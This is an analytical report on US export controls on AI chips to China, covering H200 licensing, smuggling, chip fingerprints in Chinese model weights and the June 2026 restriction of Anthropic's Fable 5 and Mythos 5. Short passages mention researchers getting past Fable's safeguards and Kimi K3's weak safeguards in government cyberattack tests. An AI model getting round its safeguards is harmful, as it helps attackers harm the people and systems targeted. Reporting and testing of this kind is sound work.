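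An independent laboratory based in the United States must test a sample from each shipment and confirm the chips' performance. This would show whether an exporter had shipped a better chip than the license allowed, but not what the buyer will do with the chips.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China. Alibaba could therefore get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai but would normally be refused the same chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia.

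### How the tariff collects the government's share

The new policy applied only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. A direct shipment from Taiwan would normally be refused.

Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on such imports the day before the rule took effect. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts chips for American data centers, research, start-ups, repairs and public agencies, so the duty falls mostly on chips bound for other countries. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, but the proclamation doesn't allow this, so the government would keep $7,500 on a chip valued at $30,000.

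Routing the chips through the United States probably had a legal purpose. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge for license applications. An import duty formally avoids both bans, although in practice it taxes sales to China. The proclamation justified the duty by citing America's dependence on foreign factories, noting that the country fully manufactures only about a tenth of the chips it needs, but that is a poor reason to tax chips that will be re-exported.

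### What Washington approved and what China let in

As of May 11, 2026, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs to Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million requested. These figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approved chips, which may not all have been delivered, had more than 17 times the computing power that Biden's unenforced rule would normally have let BIS license to a country such as India over three years.

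Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, while Tencent got all 150,000 it asked for, Baidu all 43,000 and BYD all 4,000. Former Biden official Chris McGuire called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies the Pentagon links to China's military, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

McGuire's percentage is right if it includes all four companies, but the Pentagon had not firmly listed all of them when BIS made its decisions. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, soon withdrew them, and listed them again in June. Tencent's share alone is 17 percent. Even that fits poorly with a rule meant to exclude military users, though being on the Pentagon's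 list doesn't by itself make a company a military user under BIS's definition.

China limited H200 sales more tightly than the United States did. In January 2026 Beijing reportedly told companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases such as university research. Covington (2026) warned at the time that Chinese regulators might block many of the sales that BIS licensed. Chinese officials had also considered making companies buy domestic processors alongside Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. They reportedly feared that someone could tamper with the chips on their way through the United States, the route that allowed Washington to collect its share.

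By May, the US government had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had reportedly delivered nothing. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Deliveries grew that autumn, before Nvidia stopped them in November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, fewer GPUs than Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* reported that another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter to October 25. That would be only $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, far below the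 price of an H200. Either Nvidia hadn't yet booked most of these chips as sales, or the reported number is too high.

### Does selling older chips keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the best-known case for selling chips to China. He called the export controls a "failure" that had helped Huawei become Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Developers write AI software for particular chips, mostly with Nvidia's CUDA tools, and they have to rewrite and retest it to move to Huawei's chips. On this view, each Nvidia sale keeps a Chinese developer on American tools and deprives Huawei of a customer whose money and feedback would have helped it improve. Nvidia can also spend the revenue on research.

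Trump officials adopted much of this argument. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Trump said H200 sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips. Kessler wrote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The officials' main evidence was Huawei's progress under the controls, especially its Ascend 910C processor. Flynn had given a similar warning in 2020.

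McGuire and other critics think Chinese developers lack computing power most, and that every good chip they buy therefore reduces the American lead. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said the H200 decision risked "turbo-charging" China's bid for technological and military dominance. She and Representative Gregory Meeks asked the Commerce Department to assess the chips' military potential and how many advanced chips China could make itself, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

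Meeks and Warren's question about Chinese production is the crucial one. An H200 sale takes an order away from Huawei only if Huawei can make enough chips for everyone who wants them. Otherwise, Huawei sells everything it makes anyway, and the H200 adds to China's total supply of chips.

The short-run evidence favors the critics. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS later approved more than four times as many American chips. Analysts at the investment bank Bernstein estimated in August 2025 that Chinese companies, if allowed, would spend over $15 billion that year on American AI chips to meet demand that domestic producers could not. Chinese companies also asked for 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, which suggests that they were far from having enough.

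The argument about research money is weak for a different reason, which is that Nvidia had plenty of money for research without open access to China. Open access would bring in much more, but China provided about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, when the company made a profit of $65.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

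The argument for selling chips to China is stronger over a longer period, because Huawei's output will grow and developers who get used to Nvidia's tools might keep using them. Beijing's resistance to imports supports part of this argument, since it would have had less reason to keep them out if they did nothing to weaken Chinese chipmakers. But that resistance defeats the policy, because China can't become dependent on chips it refuses to buy. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, acknowledged that China was rejecting the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, thought Beijing had conflicting aims, wanting both the best chips and domestic ones. He guessed that its security concerns would vanish if Washington offered a powerful Blackwell chip.

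Beijing's refusal also limited the harm critics feared. So few H200s had been delivered by mid-2026 that neither side could yet show a large effect.

In practice, the Trump administration had returned to something like the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022, allowing China to buy chips a generation or two behind. But unlike a sliding scale, the January rule sets fixed numerical limits, so China won't get better chips as American ones improve unless officials raise those limits.

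### Chinese companies abroad

On May 31, 2026, BIS addressed a gap in its chip export controls that it had helped create a year earlier. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had incorporated the 2023 license requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, some exporters could argue that the 2023 requirement no longer applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia might then buy Blackwell chips that its parent could not get in China.

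The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. Its promise not to enforce the newer rule covered only buyers with no headquarters or parent company in China or another embargoed country. Data centers that already had the chips could keep using and servicing them "until further notice".

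Nobody has published a reliable count of how many chips went through the gap. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites one supply-chain source who put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for the company because the Commerce Department had already told it by letter that these sales needed a license. The law firm Covington had written in January that officials were still enforcing the requirement. This makes it harder for large exporters to claim they were confused, but not every seller would have had a letter or an experienced law firm.

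McGuire said the guidance left another gap open, because TSMC and other foundries no longer had to make extra checks that their advanced chips weren't for Chinese shell companies. The guidance also didn't restrict renting.

### Bills to limit the president's discretion

Congress had given BIS broad power over licenses in 2018, and some members of both parties now wanted to take part of it back. The GAIN AI Act, from Republican Senator Jim Banks and Warren, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final law that December. BIS's January rule applied the same idea in its condition on American supply, but the administration could change that rule without Congress.

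Republican Senator Pete Ricketts and Democratic Senator Chris Coons introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act four days before the H200 announcement. The bill would have required BIS, for 30 months, to refuse licenses for chips better than those China could already buy, which would have blocked the H200. It had not passed when Trump's decision took effect.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, from Republican Representative Brian Mast, would treat chip exports more like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before approving a sale to China, and Congress would have 30 days to try to block it. Mast chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the bill by 42 votes to two in January 2026. The bill still needed to pass both chambers and then get either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. BIS kept approving H200 licenses that spring without a vote in Congress, and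 the public learned the totals only when Mast's committee released them in November.

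## What the chip controls did to Chinese AI development

US officials wanted the chip controls to leave Chinese developers short of computing power. By late 2026 those developers had far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, yet their best models were only months behind. It is hard to say how much the controls affected either outcome, because Chinese companies bought, smuggled and rented American chips throughout, and in 2025 and 2026 Beijing turned away chips that Washington was willing to let China buy.

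### China's share of the world's chips

AI chips differ so much in speed that analysts count them in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The unit ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20.

*Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to track where AI chips went. About 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. These figures don't show who uses the chips, because a Chinese company may rent chips in Malaysia and American data centers serve customers around the world.

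Huawei doesn't publish its output of AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Hudson Institute reports a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank critical of chip sales to China, which expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year. That is roughly 1 to 2 percent of the 6.9 million or so it expects for the United States.

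*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* attributes a third figure, 390,000 H200-equivalents, to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). If one B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H200s, as the chips' 8-bit speeds suggest, that is 156,000 B300s, near the top of the Institute for Progress's range. The CNAS figure is less than half the number of H200s and similar chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026.

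Huawei's chips are also individually weaker than Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, new in 2026, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei can partly make up for this by connecting more chips and using more electricity, but only if it has enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

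### The limits on Huawei's output

Memory is probably the tightest limit, because every Ascend chip needs the high-bandwidth memory that BIS cut off in December 2024. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if the company can't get foreign memory.

Huawei's share can shrink even while its production grows. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Nvidia's output grew at that rate for the next two years while Huawei's doubled each year, Nvidia's would be more than six times as large as it is now and Huawei's four times, so a 4 percent share for Huawei would drop to about 2.6 percent.

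The forecast could prove wrong if a Chinese company learns to make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. ChangXin Memory Technologies leads that effort. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that BIS had not put ChangXin on the Entity List, so it could still buy American chipmaking equipment.

Restrictions on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce chips at the scale that large models need. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies software as a second bottleneck, because the programming tools for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years and will train on domestic chips, at extra cost, when they can't get Western ones.

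Part of Huawei's progress also came from abroad. BIS concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had violated US controls in developing its Ascend chips, and some analysts believe that TSMC unknowingly made processors for the Ascend 910C. Counting all of those chips as Chinese production would overstate what China can make without foreign factories.

### What DeepSeek's models showed about cost

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 the following month. DeepSeek said in its technical report that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, which would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It used 2,048 of the chips, so the run lasted about 57 days.

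Many people took this as proof that frontier AI had become cheap. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, Nvidia had the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history as investors reconsidered how many chips the world would need.

The $5.6 million figure is believable. V3's training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so each GPU must have done about 330 trillion useful operations per second, somewhat fewer than Meta got from the H100. But the figure covers one successful run. DeepSeek's report excluded earlier research and failed experiments, and the total also leaves out salaries and the price of the hardware. At $30,000 each, 2,048 GPUs cost about $61 million. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1 is also partial, because it covers only additional training on V3's base model, which DeepSeek had already paid for.

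A fairer comparison is between V3's final run and another company's. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times as many operations as training V3, which came out five months later and matched or beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek published. Much of the reduction came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which Meta had decided against to keep training stable. DeepSeek had made a real advance in efficiency, but outsiders could not tell whether the closed American laboratories had already made similar ones.

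V3 is weak evidence that chip controls don't work, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which BIS allowed Nvidia to sell to China until October 2023. The model shows what a skilled team could do with about 2,000 chips nearly as powerful as the H100. It is little evidence of what the same team could have done with H20s or Ascends.

### How far behind the models are

In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. It measured how long open models took to reach the score of an earlier closed model on an index that combines many benchmarks. By then most of the leading open models were Chinese and nearly all of the leading closed ones were American, so the figure roughly indicates the gap between the two countries. In January Epoch had compared the countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average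 of seven months since 2023.

Both estimates depend on release dates. A closed developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, in which case the gap between laboratories is larger than the gap between their products. Developers can also train toward well-known benchmarks, which would make a trailing developer look closer to the leader than it is.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) made a more detailed comparison by jointly testing Kimi K3. They tested only its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had just announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter model and planned to publish its weights.

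Woodward and Rogoyski summarize the results of two tests. In ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the best earlier open model. The other test was a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
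|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws that gave full control over what code runs | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

On the hardest tasks, the gap looks much larger than the four-month lag on an average of benchmarks would suggest. An average can hide this because a follower gains points on the easy and medium questions first. But ten attempts is a small sample, so a model that succeeds once could have a true success rate as high as 45 percent. The ExploitBench score also has a wide margin of error.

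The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an attacker who can't get around the American companies' defenses, Kimi K3 may therefore be more useful than the table suggests.

### Smuggled chips

The models' performance reflects all the chips Chinese companies had, including those the controls were meant to keep from them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's. Those shares imply that China had about 2 million of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent, which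 is consistent with Epoch's later estimate of China's share.

Epoch reached its estimate in two ways. It added up the chips in public allegations of diversion, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. It also estimated how many sellers operated in China's gray market and how many chips each sold, which gave about 700,000.

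The first calculation depends heavily on the proportion of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch assumed about a quarter, partly based on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The second depends on what sellers told journalists, and gray-market dealers have an incentive to exaggerate.

Earlier estimates were similar. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Its central estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and reached a median estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI used the CNAS method for counting sellers. Because the three estimates are not independent, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

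China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

In the largest criminal case, federal prosecutors accused several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through another company. They explicitly allege that $510 million of it reached China in April and May 2025. The second-largest entry in Epoch AI's list, which is not based on a prosecution, concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 chips make up more than a third of the computing power in the public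 allegations, but nobody has proved that they went to China.

Prosecutions come too late for officials to learn much from them about current smuggling. Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021. It paid about $213 million in penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service.

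### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence that Chinese developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which BIS has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The study, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs), uses only the models' published weights.

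Before training begins, software fills a model's parameters with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, but a GPU divides this job among its processor cores, so the number of cores affects where in the model each number ends up. Hopper chips such as the H100 have 132 cores, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

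Training changes most of the starting values, but a few survive, for instance in the parts of a model reserved for symbols that never appeared in its training text. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and core layouts for ones that reproduced the surviving values. Six models matched Blackwell layouts:

- DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro;
- Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro;
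- MiniMax-M3;
- Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash.

Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper chips. With so many combinations, some will match by chance, but the best chance match should be about 8 standard deviations from an average result. The matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations from average.

DePue also tried the calculation on real chips. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights, while an H100 reproduced none. With the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and a B300 could not. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

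This is strong evidence about which machines generated the starting values, but weaker evidence about which machines did the training, because a developer could create those values on a few Blackwell chips and then train the model on a different kind of chip. That would be strange but possible. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code consists mostly of weights from the Hopper period, with a small part that matches Blackwell.

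DePue identified one alternative to Blackwell, an AMD MI300X set up to use 148 or 152 cores. He ruled this out for V4-Flash with further numerical tests and thought it very unlikely for the other five. There is little reason to configure the chip that way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The AMD chip also needs an export license, so this explanation would still leave open how the companies got access to it.

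Outside checking was still limited. DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed the results, but he didn't name them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that in mid-November the public code had data for only five sets of weights, and nobody outside the project had repeated all the tests on physical chips.

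The study's estimates of how many chips each company used are much less certain. They are based on each model's size and training data and assume that the whole training run used Blackwell chips. The best estimates for the five main models total 6,600 to 9,250 GPUs, while press coverage of the study put the total at about 12,000. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that the study doesn't express confidence in these numbers.

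The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and two other companies still matched Nvidia's Hopper chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialized AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the weights. If Meituan's claim is right, a Chinese company can train a large model without Nvidia chips, though its rivals evidently still prefer to use them.

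### Chips rented abroad

The weights can't show whether a Blackwell chip was in China. Renting one located in another country was generally legal until BIS's November 2026 rule, as Mahadik points out in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, using Malaysia as an example.

American officials had alleged both smuggling and renting. Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports one senior official's claim that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips and would remove the technical signs that it had done so. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and also used GB300s in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Neither official published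 evidence.

There is no good public estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, about 9 million were available to rent commercially, and Chinese customers had only part of that. But individual deals can be large. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were going into Malaysian data centers for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. At 8-bit precision, they match the speed of more than 80,000 H100s, an eighth of Epoch's middle estimate for all smuggled chips.

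Training one model takes far fewer chips than the estimated smuggled total. Unemployment Labs estimates that Kimi K3 was trained on 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. That is at most about 7,500 H100-equivalents, or around 1 percent of the smuggled total. Export controls could hardly keep a well-connected company from getting so few chips. They are more likely to limit how many experiments it runs before training and how many customers it can serve afterwards.

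### Better algorithms against more chips

Each year, developers need fewer operations to train a model to a given level of ability, because they find better algorithms and training data. Barnett cites estimates that the number falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. The estimates vary so widely partly because researchers disagree about which improvements to count.

This progress can make up for a shortage of chips, given time. Suppose a Chinese company has a tenth of the computing power of its American rival, and algorithms become three times more efficient each year. The Chinese company can match what its rival does today once its algorithms are ten times better:

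years = log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1

If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, it takes about 1.3 years.

By then the American company also has better algorithms and still has ten times the chips, so the follower has only matched what the leader could do earlier. If both have the same algorithms, the follower stays a factor of ten behind however fast those algorithms improve. It can catch up only by improving its algorithms faster than the leader does or by getting more chips.

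The follower's supply of chips also grows, which shortens the delay. The last column of this table assumes that both companies' computing power grows 2.5 times a year while the tenfold gap between them stays the same:

| Gain in algorithms per year | Years to match the leader's present level, better algorithms alone | The same, with more chips each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 0.9 |
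| 60 times | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Epoch's four-month gap is shorter than every figure in the table. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 2.5-fold, four months would correspond to only a twofold disadvantage. Benchmarks may make the followers look closer than they are, as discussed above. The companies' final training runs may also differ less in computing power than national chip totals suggest, because American companies have more customers and use much of their computing power to serve them.

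Followers also save effort because they know which approaches worked, can read published research, and in some cases distill American models. These advantages are greatest for a company close behind the leader, but they would not help it get ahead. A leader can keep its best methods secret, and finding new methods takes chips because researchers test their ideas with trial runs.

### What Chinese companies say

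Chinese executives have complained for years about limited access to chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for his company, but money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could devote much of its computing power to research, while his team used most of its own to serve customers. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

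DeepSeek was more specific in its December 2025 report on V3.2. It said V3.2's knowledge of the world was narrower than that of the leading closed models because the model had been trained with fewer total operations. The company's account is useful because it ties a particular weakness to a shortage of computing power.

Executives may slant what they say about chips, either to blame Washington for their company falling behind or to reassure shareholders that it has enough. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. In November 2026 he said the new restrictions on renting chips abroad set "everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. Both statements could be true, since Tencent may have had enough chips for training but still needed rented ones to run its services.

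Companies' actions are better evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that soon after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot ran out of computing capacity to serve it and put new subscribers on a waiting list. Because Moonshot had published the weights, companies with more chips could run the model for customers instead. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* thinks limited computing power makes publishing weights more attractive to Chinese laboratories for this reason, but doesn't consider it the whole explanation.

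### China without the controls

Determining what the controls did requires knowing how Chinese AI would have developed without them. There is no comparison country, and comparing China before and after the October 2022 controls helps little, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and changed how much AI companies worldwide wanted to spend.

Part of the gap would probably exist without the controls. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, by Epoch AI's estimate, so they would have had less money for chips even in an open market. But the chip shortage is partly responsible for their lower revenue, since companies without enough chips can't serve the customers on their waiting lists. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can also pay for chips with money from their other businesses.

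The chip controls clearly reduced what Chinese companies got for their money when they bought H20s. Between 2024 and the license requirement of April 2025, they spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At $30,000 each, the same money would have bought 600,000 H100s, or nearly three times the computing power. This comparison is rough because Nvidia might not have had that many H100s to sell at the time, and because the H20's fast memory made it worth more for running models than the calculation suggests.

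From August 2025, the Chinese government contributed to the chip shortage alongside US controls. It told companies not to buy the H20 and then blocked most H200 imports. If reports of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are accurate, those chips had about one and a half times the computing power that CNAS expected Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

The controls probably greatly reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, especially for serving customers and running experiments. Their effect on the quality of the best Chinese models was smaller and is much harder to measure. The developers of the Chinese models that came closest to the American frontier seem to have used chips that the controls were supposed to deny them. That counts against BIS's enforcement, but it also suggests that the chips were useful.

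### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that the controls helped the industry they were supposed to hold back. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, for example, describes the 2022 blockade as a catalyst. Chinese laboratories that feared losing access to Nvidia found ways to do more with less computing power, and began to use domestic chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Baidu for more of their work.

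Defenders of the controls reply that China had already decided to replace foreign chips. The Congressional Research Service dates the national policy to 2014, when the government set a goal of leading the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Beijing also tends to restrict foreign companies once Chinese ones can do the same work. Huawei launched the Ascend line in 2018, a year before BIS put the company on the Entity List. On this view, continued sales would have earned Nvidia some extra years of revenue but would not have made China give up its plans.

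The reply is right about the government but less convincing about private buyers. A state plan can pay for factories, but before the controls Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to use immature Chinese chips and unreliable software when they could order from Nvidia. The controls gave them a reason, much as Flynn had warned in 2020, and Beijing's import restrictions have since given them another.

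However, more demand can't increase chip production while the factories lack equipment and memory. So far the controls seem to have increased demand for Chinese chips much more than supply. The critics' argument will be much stronger if ChangXin or another Chinese company starts making high-bandwidth memory in large quantities, since Huawei would then have both the customers and the parts.

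## June 2026: export controls on the models themselves

The chip controls were meant to stop China from building powerful models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two existing American models. It told their developer, Anthropic, that no foreigner could use them without a license, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide. The restriction lasted 18 days. The chip controls stayed in force, but they and the reports on training runs began to look like an earlier phase of policy, because officials had now restricted who could use a finished model.

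### The voluntary review of June 2

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing. Some feared it would hold back American AI companies. An overview by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), reports that the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

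The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could:

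- ask whether a model still in development would be covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- choose those partners together with officials.

Biden's reporting duty had depended on the number of operations used in training. Trump's order depends on what a model can do, which is closer to what Gupta, Reddie and other critics of compute thresholds had wanted. But the threshold is secret, so developers can't check their own models against it, as they could with a limit on operations, which can be counted in advance. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was good at designing pathogens but bad at hacking.

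Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model. But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's powers under export control law.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations doing defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic says the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

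At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. It disabled both models for all customers but kept its older models available.

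On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations on an approved list and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him explaining that Anthropic had "committed to work with the US government on protocols and standards and releases". More than 100 American organizations and agencies regained access. The version with fewer safeguards became available again first, presumably because officials could list its users.

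The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Some of these promises continued existing work.

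Slaughter and May notes that limits on access to Mythos 5 remained for organizations outside the United States after the license requirement ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on adding international partners.

### How using a model became an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

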